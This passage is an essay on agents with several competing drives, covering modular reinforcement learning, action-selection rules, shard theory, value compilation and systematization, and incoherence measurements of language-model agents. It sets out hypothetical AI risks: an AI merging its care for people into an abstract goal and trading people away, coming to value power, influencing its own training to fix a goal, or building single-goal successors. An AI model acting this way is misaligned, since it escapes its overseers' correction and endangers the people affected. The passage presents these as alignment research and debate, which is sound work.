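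These representations resemble drives because the situation activates them and they change what the model favours. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that would keep the Assistant in a particular emotional state, though the model can look back at earlier parts of the conversation. They also did not trace a path from an emotion to a goal to a plan.

A Sokoban network with a second source of reward would allow a cleaner test of whether drives share a planner. Suppose its levels also contained food, which gave a reward only when a hunger signal was on. Researchers could switch the signal on in the middle of a level and see whether the planned route turned toward the food. If it did, and the weights that extend routes for boxes also built this one, the two drives would be sharing a planner. If the network used separate weights for food, it would have learned two specialised planners,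 so the drives would not compete for the same one.

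## Several drives competing for one planner

A Sokoban network that had to feed itself as well as push boxes would still make only one move at a time. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* describes a household robot with a similar limit, which has to use one body to charge its battery, control its temperature, do the housework and replace worn parts. Planning capacity also seems to be limited, at least in people. Few can work out a route across town and a monthly budget at once, and a memory task suppressed most planning in the two-step experiments. An agent with several drives therefore has to plan for one at a time or choose plans that partly satisfy several.

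### A separate learner for each need

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of building a simulated animal with four bodily needs. Each need had a target level of 5, but its actual level started at 0.5 and fell slightly with every step. The animal moved around a grid with a different resource concentrated near each corner, and it could see only the squares around it. If it settled at the best spot for one resource, the other three levels ran down. It had to learn within a single life of 30,000 steps.

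One version had a single model-free learner, rewarded for reducing all four needs together. The other version had four learners, each rewarded for reducing just one need. All four received the same information about the animal's surroundings and internal levels, and each gave every possible move a score. The animal added up the four scores for each move and nearly always took the move with the highest total.

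The single learner did better the longer it spent trying random moves at the start, while the modular version matched the best single learners with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between the drives takes the place of random exploration. When the learner for water steers the animal toward water, the learner for food also learns about places it would never have chosen. The comparison was fair to the single learner, since both versions had about the same number of adjustable parameters and the researchers tuned the settings on the single learner before copying them to the modular version.

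In another experiment, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20 halfway through the animal's life, higher than it had ever been. The modular version kept the other three levels near their targets, but the single learner lost control of them and did not clearly recover. The journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found that modular agents also explored without prompting, coped with change in a variety of environments, and kept meeting their needs well as the number of needs grew.

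The result with the fixed level may owe something to the reward formulas, however. If d is the distance of a level from its target, the 2022 experiment measured need like this, and the reward for a step was the fall in need:

single learner: need = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

each separate learner: need = dᵢ²

Suppose the animal brings its water level from 2 below target to 1 below, with every other level on target. Both formulas give a reward of 4 − 1 = 3. If the fourth level is instead stuck at 20, which is 15 above its target, the separate learner for water still gets 3 for the same improvement. The single learner gets only about 0.03, because the stuck level's term is by far the largest under the square root. So the single learner may have failed partly because it got almost no reward for improving the other three levels. Rewarding it with the sum of the four separate rewards would be a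 fairer test.

Neither version had a planner. All the learners were model-free, and with a discount factor of 0.5, a reward ten steps away counted for about a thousandth of its value. The experiments therefore only suggest how drives might share a planner, though they are good evidence about drives that share a body.

Changing drives don't require separate learners either. In *Neural Networks With Motivation*, a single learner controls an agent that moves between four rooms offering water, food, sleep and play. The reward for being in a room is multiplied by the agent's current motivation for what the room offers. That motivation grows while the agent goes without and drops to zero when it enters that room. The agent might alternate between two rooms or migrate around all four.

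### Three rules for settling a conflict

Adding up scores is only one way to choose between drives. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, sets it beside several others, including these two:

- **Strongest wins.** Each drive proposes its favourite action, and the agent takes the proposal with the highest score.
- **Most to lose wins.** Each drive proposes its favourite action, and the agent obeys the drive that would lose most if it didn't get its way.

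Take a bear that is both hungry and thirsty and has three places to go. The scores are invented:

| | Carcass on a dry ridge | Stream with a few fish | Patch of juicy fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for hunger | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Score for thirst | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Sum | 11 | 14 | 15 |

If the bear adds the scores, it goes to the fruit. If the strongest drive wins, the bear goes to the carcass, because hunger's best score is 10 and thirst's is 8. If the drive with the most to lose wins, the bear goes to the stream, because thirst would lose 8 − 1 = 7 at the carcass, while hunger would lose 10 − 6 = 4 at the stream. Only the sum can lead the bear to the fruit, since the fruit isn't the highest-scoring option for either drive.

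Humphrys called the most-to-lose rule W-learning, after the weight W that each drive attaches to its proposal. A drive can learn this weight without understanding what its rivals are doing. Whenever another drive gets its way, the losing drive compares what it had expected from its own action with what it actually got, and moves W toward the difference:

W ← (expected value of own action) − (reward received + discounted value of the new situation)

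The winner's weight does not change. A drive loses nothing when it wins, so updating the winner's weight too would push it toward zero, and the contest would never end.

Humphrys tested the rules on a simulated house robot that had to pick up dirt, watch strangers, put out fires, return to its plug and keep out of the family's way. A single learner scored 6.3 points per 100 steps, and a hand-written program with a strict order of priorities scored 8.6. Letting the strongest drive win scored 15.3, and W-learning scored between 13.4 and 14.9, depending on how much information about the situation went into each drive's weight. Having the drives compare their losses directly before every move scored highest, at 18.2.

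These scores make the competing drives look somewhat better than they are, because Humphrys used an evolutionary search to set how strongly each drive was rewarded and kept the combinations that scored best on the overall task. Nothing inside the finished robot represented that overall score, but the search had used it to balance the drives. A population of animals under natural selection would be in much the same position.

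Humphrys did not test adding the scores, but predicted that it would work badly with many drives. The agent might dither between goals, and one urgent drive might be outweighed by many that are nearly satisfied. Dulberg and colleagues' animal used this rule and did well, perhaps because it had only four drives and because its rewards grew with need, which gave urgent drives more weight in the total. Under the squared formula, bringing a level from 3 below target to 2 below earns 5, while bringing it from 1 below to the target earns only 1.

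The rule also affects whether an agent with several drives is really a hybrid. Simpkins and Isbell (2019) explain in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* that adding scores can produce the best behaviour for the combined reward if the rewards are on comparable scales and each learner bases its scores on what the whole agent will actually do next. Such an agent has several learners but behaves as though it had one objective. The learners in Dulberg and colleagues' animal did not meet the second condition, because each calculated its scores as if it would control every later move.

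### Scores without a common scale

All three rules assume that a score of 8 for thirst means the same as a score of 8 for hunger. If every thirst score were ten times as high, a bear driven only by thirst would behave as before. But the thirsty and hungry bear would go to the stream under all three rules, or to the carcass if the hunger scores were ten times as high instead.

Simpkins and Isbell describe a proof by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, published in 2006, that no rule can get around this completely. It builds on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, with drives in place of voters. Once there are three or more actions, no rule for combining drives can meet all five of these conditions:

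1. It works for any set of drives.
2. If every drive prefers an action, the agent takes it.
3. The choice between two actions doesn't depend on whether some third action is available.
4. Multiplying all of one drive's scores by the same number doesn't change the choice.
5. No drive gets its way every time.

An obvious repair is to rescale each drive's scores so that its worst option counts as 0 and its best as 1. The bear's totals are then 1 for the carcass, 1 for the stream and about 1.36 for the fruit, however large the original numbers were. But suppose the bear can also reach a bog that scores −10 for hunger and 1 for thirst. The bog is a bad choice, but including it widens the range of hunger scores, so the carcass, stream and fruit now count as 1, 0.8 and 0.9 for that drive. The totals become 1, 1.8 and about 1.76, and the bear goes to the stream instead of the fruit, so the repair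 breaks the third condition in order to satisfy the fourth.

Simpkins and Isbell show the practical damage with a simulated rabbit that has one learner for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf-avoiding learner's rewards by ten, a rabbit that added up the learners' scores ended up performing worse. The same change didn't hurt the performance of a rabbit with an arbitrator, an extra learner that ignored the scores and learned which of the other two learners to follow in each situation.

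But the arbitrator needed its own reward, called "LiveLongProsper", which gave 1 for eating, 0.5 for a step spent safely without food, and 0 for meeting the wolf. This reward solved the problem of scale by giving the rabbit an overall objective, which was also used to judge the results. A rabbit built this way is close to a fixed-objective agent with two specialised routines.

In an agent without such an objective, something else has to determine how much weight each drive gets. *Value Formation*, alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis's theoretical account of how trained agents might acquire their goals, does not put the drives on a common scale. In that account, one heuristic's strength might range from 0 to 10 and another's from 30 to 500, so the weaker one always loses when they conflict. Evolution or training can balance the drives well enough for familiar conditions, but that balance may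 not be sensible in unfamiliar ones, even if each drive is harmless on its own.

### How a drive can control a planner

So far, drives have competed over actions. With a planner, they can also compete over plans, because a drive can affect a plan before, during or after the search for it. *Value Formation* distinguishes three ways a heuristic can control a general-purpose planner, and the journalist who plans her day around interviews can illustrate each.

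A drive can supply the goal. The journalist's tooth starts to hurt while she is outlining an article, and soon she is working out how to see a dentist before her deadline. The pain has given her a new problem, and she approaches it with the same skill she was using on the article.

A drive can bias the search. Back at work, she plans how to get hospital records for a story. A former colleague could obtain them in an hour, but he once humiliated her in a meeting, and whenever she starts to think of him, her attention shifts to something else. She ends up with a competent plan that takes three weeks.

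A drive can also override the planner's result. She has decided to ask the minister a hostile question at the press conference, but when her turn comes, she feels everyone in the room looking at her and asks about the timetable instead.

Someone who could read her plans would notice the toothache at once, since finding a dentist appears as the goal. They could detect the override by comparing what she planned with what she did. Bias in the search is the hardest to detect, because the plan serves its stated goal and she follows it. An observer would have to know which other options she might have considered. Morris and colleagues' experiments on food and months suggest that stored values affect which options come to mind, though none tested aversions like hers.

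Any of the three rules could operate at any of these points. If only the strongest drive supplies the goal, the drives take turns, and each planning call serves one drive. If the planner instead receives a combined goal, such as getting food and water in one trip, it can search for a plan that no drive would have proposed. Compromise is therefore more valuable with a planner than without one. The bear could choose the fruit only because the patch was already one of its options, but with a planner it might work out that it could drag the carcass to the stream.

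### Would a drive plan against its rivals?

A drive with access to a planner could in principle use it to keep other drives from becoming active. Suppose a journalist wants to finish an article by evening and knows she will spend an hour on her phone if it lights up. So she asks a colleague to keep the phone until six. This is precommitment, an action that limits one's own later choices.

For this to happen, the drive to finish the article has to control planning while the rival drive is inactive. Her world model has to include herself, particularly how a lit screen will change what she wants. She also has to plan far enough ahead to reach that moment, because if she planned only five minutes ahead, she would have no reason to involve the colleague.

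The psychiatrist George Ainslie explained why people so often need such measures. If the value of a reward fell by the same proportion with each day of delay, as it does with the discount factor γ, the preference between two future rewards would never reverse merely because time had passed. Ainslie argued that value instead falls steeply at short delays and slowly at long ones:

value = A / (1 + kD)

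A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k sets how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 1 per day and the person can have either a reward of 50 on Friday or a reward of 100 the following Wednesday. Ten days before that Friday, the smaller reward is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the larger one 100/16, or about 6.3, so the person plans to wait. On Friday, the smaller reward is worth 50 and the larger one only 100/6, or about 17. Someone who foresees this reversal has a reason to put the smaller reward out of reach while waiting still looks better.

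Ainslie described people as populations of interests that bargain with each other over time, and listed several ways long-term interests defend themselves. A person can use an outside constraint, as the journalist does with her phone. They can keep their attention off the temptation, or stop an emotion before it builds up. They can also adopt a personal rule, so that one drink counts as a sign of how every later evening will go. Diverting attention comes closest to preventing a rival drive from being triggered, since a cue has no effect if the person never notices it.

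Precommitment does not always require much planning, though. In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, pigeons could peck a key for a little food at once or wait for more. They nearly always pecked. Ainslie then let them peck a different key beforehand, which kept the tempting option from appearing. Three of the ten pigeons learned to do this consistently, and they stopped when it no longer had that effect. Pecking the early key probably became a habit because it led to more food; it seems unlikely that the birds had thought about their own weakness. An agent's drives can therefore come to suppress one another through reward alone.

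### Several agents or one that switches goals

Describing a person's interests as bargaining with each other suggests that the person contains several agents, each with its own beliefs and plans. Plato inferred a divided soul from inner conflict, and IAI's *You are both one self and many selves* leaves open whether such conflict reveals more than one agent. The alternative is that a person is one agent with one planner, and that drives compete to determine what the planner works on.

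Both views allow drives to compete in parallel, but they disagree about whether drives also plan in parallel. Suppose a friend invites the journalist to a party on the night before a deadline, and she accepts within seconds, before she thinks of the deadline. On the subagent view, the drive for company may have hurried her to keep the drive to work from objecting. If she is instead one agent switching goals, the explanation can be simpler. She has learned to reply quickly because, in the past, quick replies led to enjoyable evenings and slow ones to evenings at her desk. The effect is the same as if one part of her had outwitted another, but no part of her planned it.

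Self-deception is the best evidence for the subagent view. People can pursue status with some ingenuity for years while sincerely denying that they care about it, and simple associations seem unlikely to explain all of that. But the ingenuity may come from ordinary planning toward respectable goals. A man who wants to help his committee run better can plan his own promotion in detail, as long as a learned aversion stops him from asking why his proposals always put him in charge.

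Keeping the planner busy would help tell the two views apart. Experimenters could teach people a game in which a temptation appears at unpredictable times and players can block it in advance only by working out a new method each time. Then they would add a demanding second task. If a drive can plan by itself in the background, people should still find new ways to block the temptation. If all the drives depend on one planner, people should be able to use only well-practised methods. The earlier finding that a memory task suppresses planning favours a shared planner, though the people in that experiment were pursuing only one kind of reward.

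When drives share a planner, each can have a strategy only while it controls a planning call, but what it sets up during that call can last much longer. By three o'clock, the journalist may have forgotten about the article and badly want her phone, but her colleague still has it and has promised not to give it back.

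## Whether a hybrid agent turns into a single-goal agent

The journalist likes her phone as much as ever when she gets it back at six, so her conflict remains. Some alignment theorists expect a more capable agent to settle such conflicts permanently by working out what its drives are for and then pursuing only that. If they are right, a hybrid agent is a stage on the way to a single-goal agent, and watching the hybrid may reveal little about the agent it becomes. Much of the debate goes back to two theoretical models from 2022, which largely agree about how a hybrid forms but disagree about whether it lasts.

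### How reinforcement could build a hybrid

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile and finds it rewarding. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke. Over time this produces a friendship "shard", which is roughly a drive that influences decisions when certain contexts activate it.

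Planning develops gradually. Pope and Turner imagine a baby who has learned to grab and drink any juice in front of her. As her world model improves, she starts tracking juice she can't see. One day she happens to turn around, finds the juice behind her and drinks it. The reward strengthens turning around when she believes there is juice behind her. By this age she can predict what her movements will do, so rewards can strengthen a habit of choosing movements she expects to bring juice into view. That habit is already a crude planner, and her other drives can come to use it too.

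On this account, the agent need not adopt reward as its goal, because reward strengthens whatever thoughts came before it. In the baby's case, those thoughts were about juice.

One critic objected that the theory starts with reflexes such as "if juice is near, grab it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and desires and bargain with each other, but doesn't describe the steps in between. If the shards are small rational agents, the theory still has to explain how rational agents arise. One of the theory's developers replied that the gap was smaller than the critic claimed, but still substantial.

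The juice story involves only a few seconds of foresight. When someone orders a cake for next week, the reward comes a week after the decision, so it isn't clear how reinforcement would strengthen the right thoughts. Another critic suggested that people mostly copy such long-range plans from one another. In that case, an agent might have many separate planning habits rather than a general planner that its drives share.

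### A planner that works out what its habits are for

Ruthenis's model in *Value Formation* concentrates on what happens once a general planner exists. It begins with an agent that has a world model, M, and a set of heuristics. Each heuristic is a function from part of the world model to some of the agent's actions:

h: Mₛ → Aₛ

For example, a camper's heuristic might take in "night, unfamiliar forest, crunching sounds nearby" and return "look toward the noise and get ready to fight". Each heuristic also has an activation strength, which determines how much influence it has when heuristics conflict.

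Heuristics alone are not enough in a varied world. As Ruthenis pointed out in a comment on johnswentworth's essay about general-purpose search, agents often face situations unlike any they have met before, and if failure is fatal, this favours agents that can solve new problems. Training or evolution therefore eventually adds a planner:

planner: (M, G) → A

G lists things in the world model, M, with a target value for each, such as a large distance to the nearest predator. The planner returns the actions, A, that should bring those things as close as possible to their targets if M is accurate.

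The obvious design would set G to whatever earns the most reward and let the planner run everything, which would produce a fixed-objective agent. Ruthenis argues that training would not normally do this, because it is greedy, meaning that it makes only changes that improve performance a little straight away. It would face three obstacles:

- The world model may have no concept of what earns the reward. Stone Age people knew nothing about genes, so evolution could not have given their planners the goal of spreading them.
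- The heuristics contain knowledge that the world model lacks. The camper gets ready to fight without knowing why. If the planner simply replaced her heuristics, she would lose that knowledge and do worse.
- Even with the right concept available, turning it into a usable goal could take many small changes, and the planner would contribute nothing until the last of them.

A planner that works for the existing heuristics is useful immediately, so greedy training builds a hybrid first. But Ruthenis doesn't expect it to stay one. The planner works better when it can use what the heuristics know, so training also favours agents that examine themselves. Ruthenis calls the next stage value compilation:

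1. The agent notices which situations activate each heuristic, and imagines other situations to see how it would react.
2. It infers a goal for each heuristic. The camper concludes that her alarm helps her to avoid an ambush. She can now choose a campsite away from a noisy waterfall or warn her child about strange sounds, which the alarm alone would not have led her to do.
3. It looks for a single outcome that several of these goals help to bring about. If it finds one, it pursues that outcome directly and stops caring about the original goals.
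4. If goals conflict and no such outcome exists, it weighs them by their activation strengths. When a merged goal always loses, the agent can split it into the goals it came from and try to satisfy those another way. A smoker who cares about health might realize that smoking was a way to relax and feel cool, and carry a stylish fidget toy instead.
5. It repeats the process until it has only a few goals, or perhaps one.

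The third step can change behaviour a great deal. Ruthenis imagines a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows. He decides that he really values status, and from then on he will happily exchange them for yachts and champagne. Ruthenis worries that an AI with a drive to care for people might similarly decide that people are just one example of something more abstract, and trade them for another example.

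Shard theorists hoped that one strong drive to value humans would keep its influence as an AI's values developed. Under value compilation, even a strong drive could disappear into a broader goal.

### Why the order of merging matters

Ruthenis gives the example of a person with three equally strong heuristics about spiders. She enjoys looking at them, enjoys learning about them, and wants to flee when one is near. She lives in a country with few spiders, but she sees pictures and reads facts about them online every day. The first two heuristics are often active and the third rarely is, so she merges the first two into "I like spiders".

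Then she moves to a country full of spiders and finds she is afraid of them. She might decide that she likes spiders from a distance, or suppress the fear because it conflicts with what she now thinks she values. If she had lived among spiders from the start, she might have concluded that they were fairly interesting but frightening.

The early merger matters because "I like spiders" covers more situations than the tastes that were merged into it. An agent can enjoy pictures of spiders and run away from a live one without conflict, but running away does conflict with liking spiders in general. Two agents with identical drives can therefore end up with different goals because they met the same situations in a different order, so predicting a hybrid's goals requires knowing its history as well as its drives.

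Some AIs may be able to undo a merger of values more easily than people can. In people, a merged value can become a new drive and take over the rewards that had reinforced the old ones. An AI whose weights no longer change would keep its original heuristics, so it could undo a bad merger and start again. People can sometimes undo a merger too. Someone who stops believing in God may decide that they had wanted a sense of purpose or a community, and look for these elsewhere.

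An agent with only one goal is not yet a fixed-objective agent if it can still take that goal apart. Ruthenis expects the goal to become fixed later, once a superintelligent agent can control its own training well enough to write the goal into its parameters.

### Money, speed and unfamiliar places

Ruthenis gives several reasons for an agent to merge its goals. One is that other people could exploit an agent whose drives take turns. Suppose a woman has a spa booking for Saturday. Every morning she feels energetic and would pay up to £3 to exchange it for a climbing class. Every evening she is tired and would pay up to £3 to change back. A trader offers her each exchange for £2:

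| | Exchange | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | Spa for climbing | £2 |
| Monday evening | Climbing for spa | £4 |
| Tuesday morning | Spa for climbing | £6 |
| Friday evening | Climbing for spa | £20 |

By Friday evening, she has paid £20 and has the same spa booking she started with. Each exchange looked like a bargain because she paid £2 for something worth £3 to her at the time. Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one, although together they are certain to leave it worse off. If she had ranked the two bookings the same way all week, she would have paid at most once.

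The loss gives her a reason to change something, but she can stop it without adopting a single objective. She could learn a habit of never paying to reverse an exchange. The pressure to change also depends on how often anyone offers her such trades. Money pumps would push an agent all the way to one objective only if they were so common and varied that fixing them one at a time took more effort than adopting one consistent ranking.

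Ruthenis also argues that speed favors a single goal. If an agent has to go through a long list of goals and settle their conflicts before it acts, someone may attack it and take its food in the meantime. But pursuing a single broad goal can be slow too. Someone who wants only to maximize human welfare has to work out the effects of telling a lie, whereas an honest person just doesn't lie. Alignment researcher Richard Ngo points out in *Value systematization* (2023) that an agent can save such conclusions and reuse them, and that people with many rules also lose time when the rules clash. So speed is a good reason to keep fast habits, but it does little to settle whether they should all serve one goal.

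A better argument is that goals generalize to new situations better than habits do. Someone who had learned the customs of one small society would be lost in an alien civilization unless they had worked out that the customs were there to make people happy. Then they could ask what makes the aliens happy. Training can't cover every situation in advance because, as a comment on *in defense of wrapper minds* points out, it gives the agent feedback on only a tiny part of an almost unlimited range.

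However, this argument supports broad goals, and an agent can have several of them. A shard theorist who commented on Ruthenis's model expected drives such as going home or making people happy to carry over to new environments well enough. A visitor to the aliens who valued happiness, honesty and learning could use those values to decide what to do, without combining them into a single goal.

### Avoiding sure losses without a single ranking

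The woman with the spa booking loses money because whichever drive is active decides alone. Suppose instead that both drives can always veto a trade. Her drive for fitness blocks any trade that gives up the climbing class, and her drive for rest blocks any trade that gives up the spa. She keeps whatever she has, so the trader earns nothing.

Her preferences are now incomplete. She prefers neither booking, but she isn't indifferent between them. If she were, adding a free drink to one would make her prefer it, whereas here her drives would still conflict.

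Incomplete preferences can still lead to a loss if no drive can veto an exchange. Suppose someone accepts any exchange unless she prefers what she already has, and she has no preference between a climbing class and a spa visit, with or without a £10 voucher. She exchanges the spa visit and voucher for the class, then exchanges the class for the spa visit alone, which leaves her £10 worse off. She can prevent this by remembering what she has given up and never accepting anything that all her drives rank below it. An agent can therefore avoid sure losses without ranking all its options in a single order.

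Vetoes have a cost, though. Imagine two offers:

| | Effect on fitness | Effect on rest |
|---|---|---|
| First offer | +5 | −1 |
| Second offer | −1 | +5 |
| Both together | +4 | +4 |

If the woman considers the offers separately, each drive blocks one of them and she gets nothing. If her planner can foresee both, it can combine them into a package that neither drive would block. An agent that made every such bargain would trade fitness for rest at a fairly constant rate, since otherwise some further package would benefit both drives. To an observer, it would look much like an agent maximizing a weighted sum of fitness and rest.

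An agent can behave consistently in this way without its drives merging. Pope made a related point in the discussion of nostalgebraist's *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022). Pope thought a person's ideal decisions would come from a negotiated balance among all their values rather than from one narrow idea of what they really want.

Another commenter, interstice, argued that this difference matters for safety even if the two designs would ideally lead to the same outcome. A small error in a single-goal agent's objective could destroy everything of value, while a balance among many humanlike minds might still turn out well if their initial design was slightly wrong. That seems plausible for errors in one drive, but the balance offers less protection if one drive can override all the others.

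### Habits that get in the way

An agent's habits of thought can also interfere with merging. In Ruthenis's model, someone may reject any line of reasoning that ends with hating their friends, or decide to keep a rule after seeing that a broader principle could replace it. Ruthenis suggests that some people become deontologists this way, keeping rules such as "don't kill" even where breaking them would save lives. A drive that can interfere like this will affect the final result more than an equally strong drive that can't.

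A commenter on *Value Formation* asked why a planning call made for one drive would allow the agent to merge that drive into something else. Ruthenis replied that most planning calls are too narrow to include protecting the drive. A call to find an escape from certain death ends when the agent finds one, and preserving the agent's fear of death for next year isn't part of that search. The commenter thought far-sighted calls would gradually take over by eliminating the short-sighted ones. Ruthenis doubted it, because an agent that got rid of its fast heuristics would not last long in a fight.

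Planning further ahead may therefore either keep an agent a hybrid or turn it into a single-goal agent. A drive that plans years ahead might prevent a merger that would weaken it, or it might suppress its rivals and become the only goal. In the same exchange, Ruthenis considered whether developers could stop compilation partway, before an AI merged its care for people into something else. He thought the idea looked promising, but nobody in the discussion knew how to do it.

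People are the best evidence that hybrid agents can stay hybrid. They are capable of general-purpose planning and can reflect on their values for decades, but nearly all of them still want many things. This is only moderate evidence about AI, because people can't easily rewrite their drives. A man may decide that only his research matters, but he will still get hungry. An AI that could edit its own weights, or influence its training, would not face the same limit.

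### Why an agent would replace its own values

Ngo describes a process similar to value compilation, called value systematization, in which an agent learns to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo thinks agents balance simplicity against conservatism, the wish to keep their existing values. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on overall welfare, have gone a long way toward simplicity. A person who once valued honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only when it does some good, and start lying whenever that seems useful.

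An AI might likewise begin by valuing curiosity, access to tools and a stock of resources, and later see all three as ways of gaining power over the world. But Ngo also gives reasons to expect AIs to systematize their values less than people do. Artificial networks have more room for complicated values than brains do, so they have less need to simplify. Even people don't simplify everything. For example, they rarely look for a general principle behind their taste in food.

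Ngo also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which a broad value becomes narrower. An AI that values resources in general may end up valuing only money if it continues training in environments where money is the only resource. This could work against a hidden broad goal that rarely affects what the AI does, because training may lead the AI to value good behaviour directly if that is simpler. But concretization could also help produce a single-goal agent. Once most of an agent's values have merged, a leftover value adds a lot of complexity for little benefit, so training may remove it.

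In the discussion of *Value systematization*, Ruthenis reported moving away from a nearly identical model. If an agent values three things for their own sake, it has no reason to start valuing a fourth just because it would explain the other three. At most, the agent would use the fourth as a shortcut and check the results against its original values. An agent that loved Alice and Bob might work to improve the whole economy for their sake without coming to love everyone. Ruthenis now suspects that when people replace their values this way, it is often because they have forgotten which goals were only means.

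Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to be worth keeping unchanged. Someone who hasn't worked out what counts as lying, or what to do when honesty conflicts with kindness, doesn't yet have a definite value to preserve. Another commenter asked why the person couldn't follow whichever value felt stronger at the time, as people constantly do.

Ruthenis seems right about clear values and Ngo about vague ones. A thirsty baby can want juice without working out what counts as juice, but someone who cares about fairness soon meets cases where it's unclear what is fair. If this is right, agents should merge their abstract values more readily than their simple drives, which fits the contrast between morality and food. An agent might then reduce its principles to one and still be a hybrid, because its simpler drives would keep competing with that principle.

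### Becoming a single-goal agent or building one

nostalgebraist argued in the follow-up that people should try above all to avoid creating wrapper-minds. Such an agent's knowledge would keep growing while its goal stayed as crude as on the first day, like an adult genius serving an eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. Anyone whose preferences differed even slightly from its own would have reason to fear it. But nostalgebraist did not think such agents were inevitable, since humans are not built this way and trained networks generally don't seem to be either.

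Vladimir Nesov thought this argument missed the main disagreement. He argued that even if the first advanced AIs have many changeable values, they may later become single-goal agents or build them, because such agents would use the universe's resources more efficiently. Donald Hobson argued that most agents with changeable goals would be nothing like people. For example, one might make paperclips until it saw a walrus in a hat and then switch to staples. Charlie Steiner added that a fixed goal could allow for change, and that an AI's uncertainty about its goals is no reason to trust it.

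Another commenter, Darcey, described a hypothetical agent that is hard to classify. It always maximizes paperclips but learns from people what a paperclip is. If people start to use the word for something else, the agent makes that instead, so its goal stays fixed in one sense and changes in another.

Turner asked Nesov what would push trained networks toward a single goal, and said that nobody had observed a network with a goal that was active in every situation. Researchers have since described a Sokoban network as pursuing a goal by internal reasoning, but it learned only one game, with one kind of goal, so it doesn't show what would happen to a network with several kinds of goal.

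Nesov's suggestion that hybrids might build single-goal agents is harder to answer, because the hybrid itself would not have to change. A drive for efficiency could use one long planning call to design a successor, which would keep working after the drive became inactive. But to build one, the hybrid would have to express all its values as one fixed goal, and it could lose anything it left out. An AI that needed help could instead run copies of itself, which would already share its values. A cautious hybrid would probably prefer copies, but hybrids are not always cautious.

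### Tests that could separate the two views

For a hybrid to become a single-goal agent by the route Ruthenis first described, it must be able to understand its drives and change or overrule them. Merging them into one goal must also work better than fixing conflicts one by one. The agent needs some reason to replace its old goals instead of using the merged goal as a shortcut, and none of its habits can be strong enough to stop the process. For hybrids to last, at least one of these conditions must keep failing as agents become more capable, and hybrids must not hand control to single-goal successors.

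A version of outcome devaluation could test whether drives have merged. Suppose the vain man moves to a town where people see silk pillows as a sign of low status. He will lose interest in the pillows if a desire for status has replaced his old tastes, but he will still want them if he has kept those tastes and uses status only as a shortcut.

Researchers could do the same with a trained agent. They could give it separate rewards for collecting food and building shelters in a world where both protect its health, then change the world so that food no longer helps. An agent that had merged the two drives into a concern for health would stop collecting food. The test would need to give the agent time to plan, because even an agent that had merged its drives might keep collecting food out of habit if rushed.

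A second test would use money pumps. After the agent had learned to refuse one, the researchers would offer it another that involved different drives. An agent that had only learned to refuse the first should accept the second, while an agent with one consistent ranking should refuse it immediately. Because an agent whose drives had vetoes might refuse it too, the researchers would also offer pairs of trades like the two above, one at a time and without warning. An agent with vetoes would refuse both trades, while an agent with a single ranking that gave the drives equal weight would accept both.

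Running either test only once would not settle much, because both sides expect hybrids to exist at some stage. Researchers would have to repeat the tests as the same agent became better at planning and learned more about its own drives.

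## How far one goal explains what language-model agents do

Those tests would need an agent whose drives the researchers trained themselves. People who study language-model agents rarely have one, because a developer has already trained the model on far more than an outsider can trace. They have mostly asked the simpler question of whether an agent's behaviour looks like the pursuit of one goal when the agent does something its users didn't want.

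### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

An agent that competently pursued the wrong goal should keep going wrong in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely the separate attempts scatter around that average. Incoherence is then the share of the error that comes from variance:

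incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose two models write programs that should pass four tests, and every program passes three of them. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and measure error as the average squared distance from a perfect result. The steady model always fails the last test. Its average results on the four tests are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so its bias² is 0.25 and its variance is 0. The erratic model fails each test a quarter of the time. Its average result on every test is 0.75, so its bias² is 0.25² = 0.0625 and its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Both models have a total error of 0.25. Incoherence is the share of that error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the steady model and 0.75 for the erratic one.

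The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, though about as accurate. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most of them. A long attempt may therefore be more a sign of incoherence than a cause of it.

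Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although this last trend was noisy.

A system can pursue a single goal and still make inconsistent errors, as another of the researchers' experiments shows. They trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure whose only objective is to reach the lowest point of a mathematical surface, step by step. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so scatter made up more of the remaining error. The networks seem to have learned the objective before they learned to pursue it consistently, much as a darts player with a shaky hand aims at the board but scatters the darts.

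Consistent error doesn't prove that an agent has a goal. Someone who goes to the office on every public holiday out of habit makes the same mistake each time. A hybrid agent could therefore score high or low on incoherence, depending on whether each attempt activates the same drive.

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to doubt that AIs will become single-goal agents. A language model moves from state to state as it writes, and almost none of the possible systems that do this minimize one fixed quantity. Such an optimizer is therefore unlikely to appear by accident. But systems that write working programs are also very rare, and training produces them, so the argument is little evidence about what happens when developers reward models for reaching goals.

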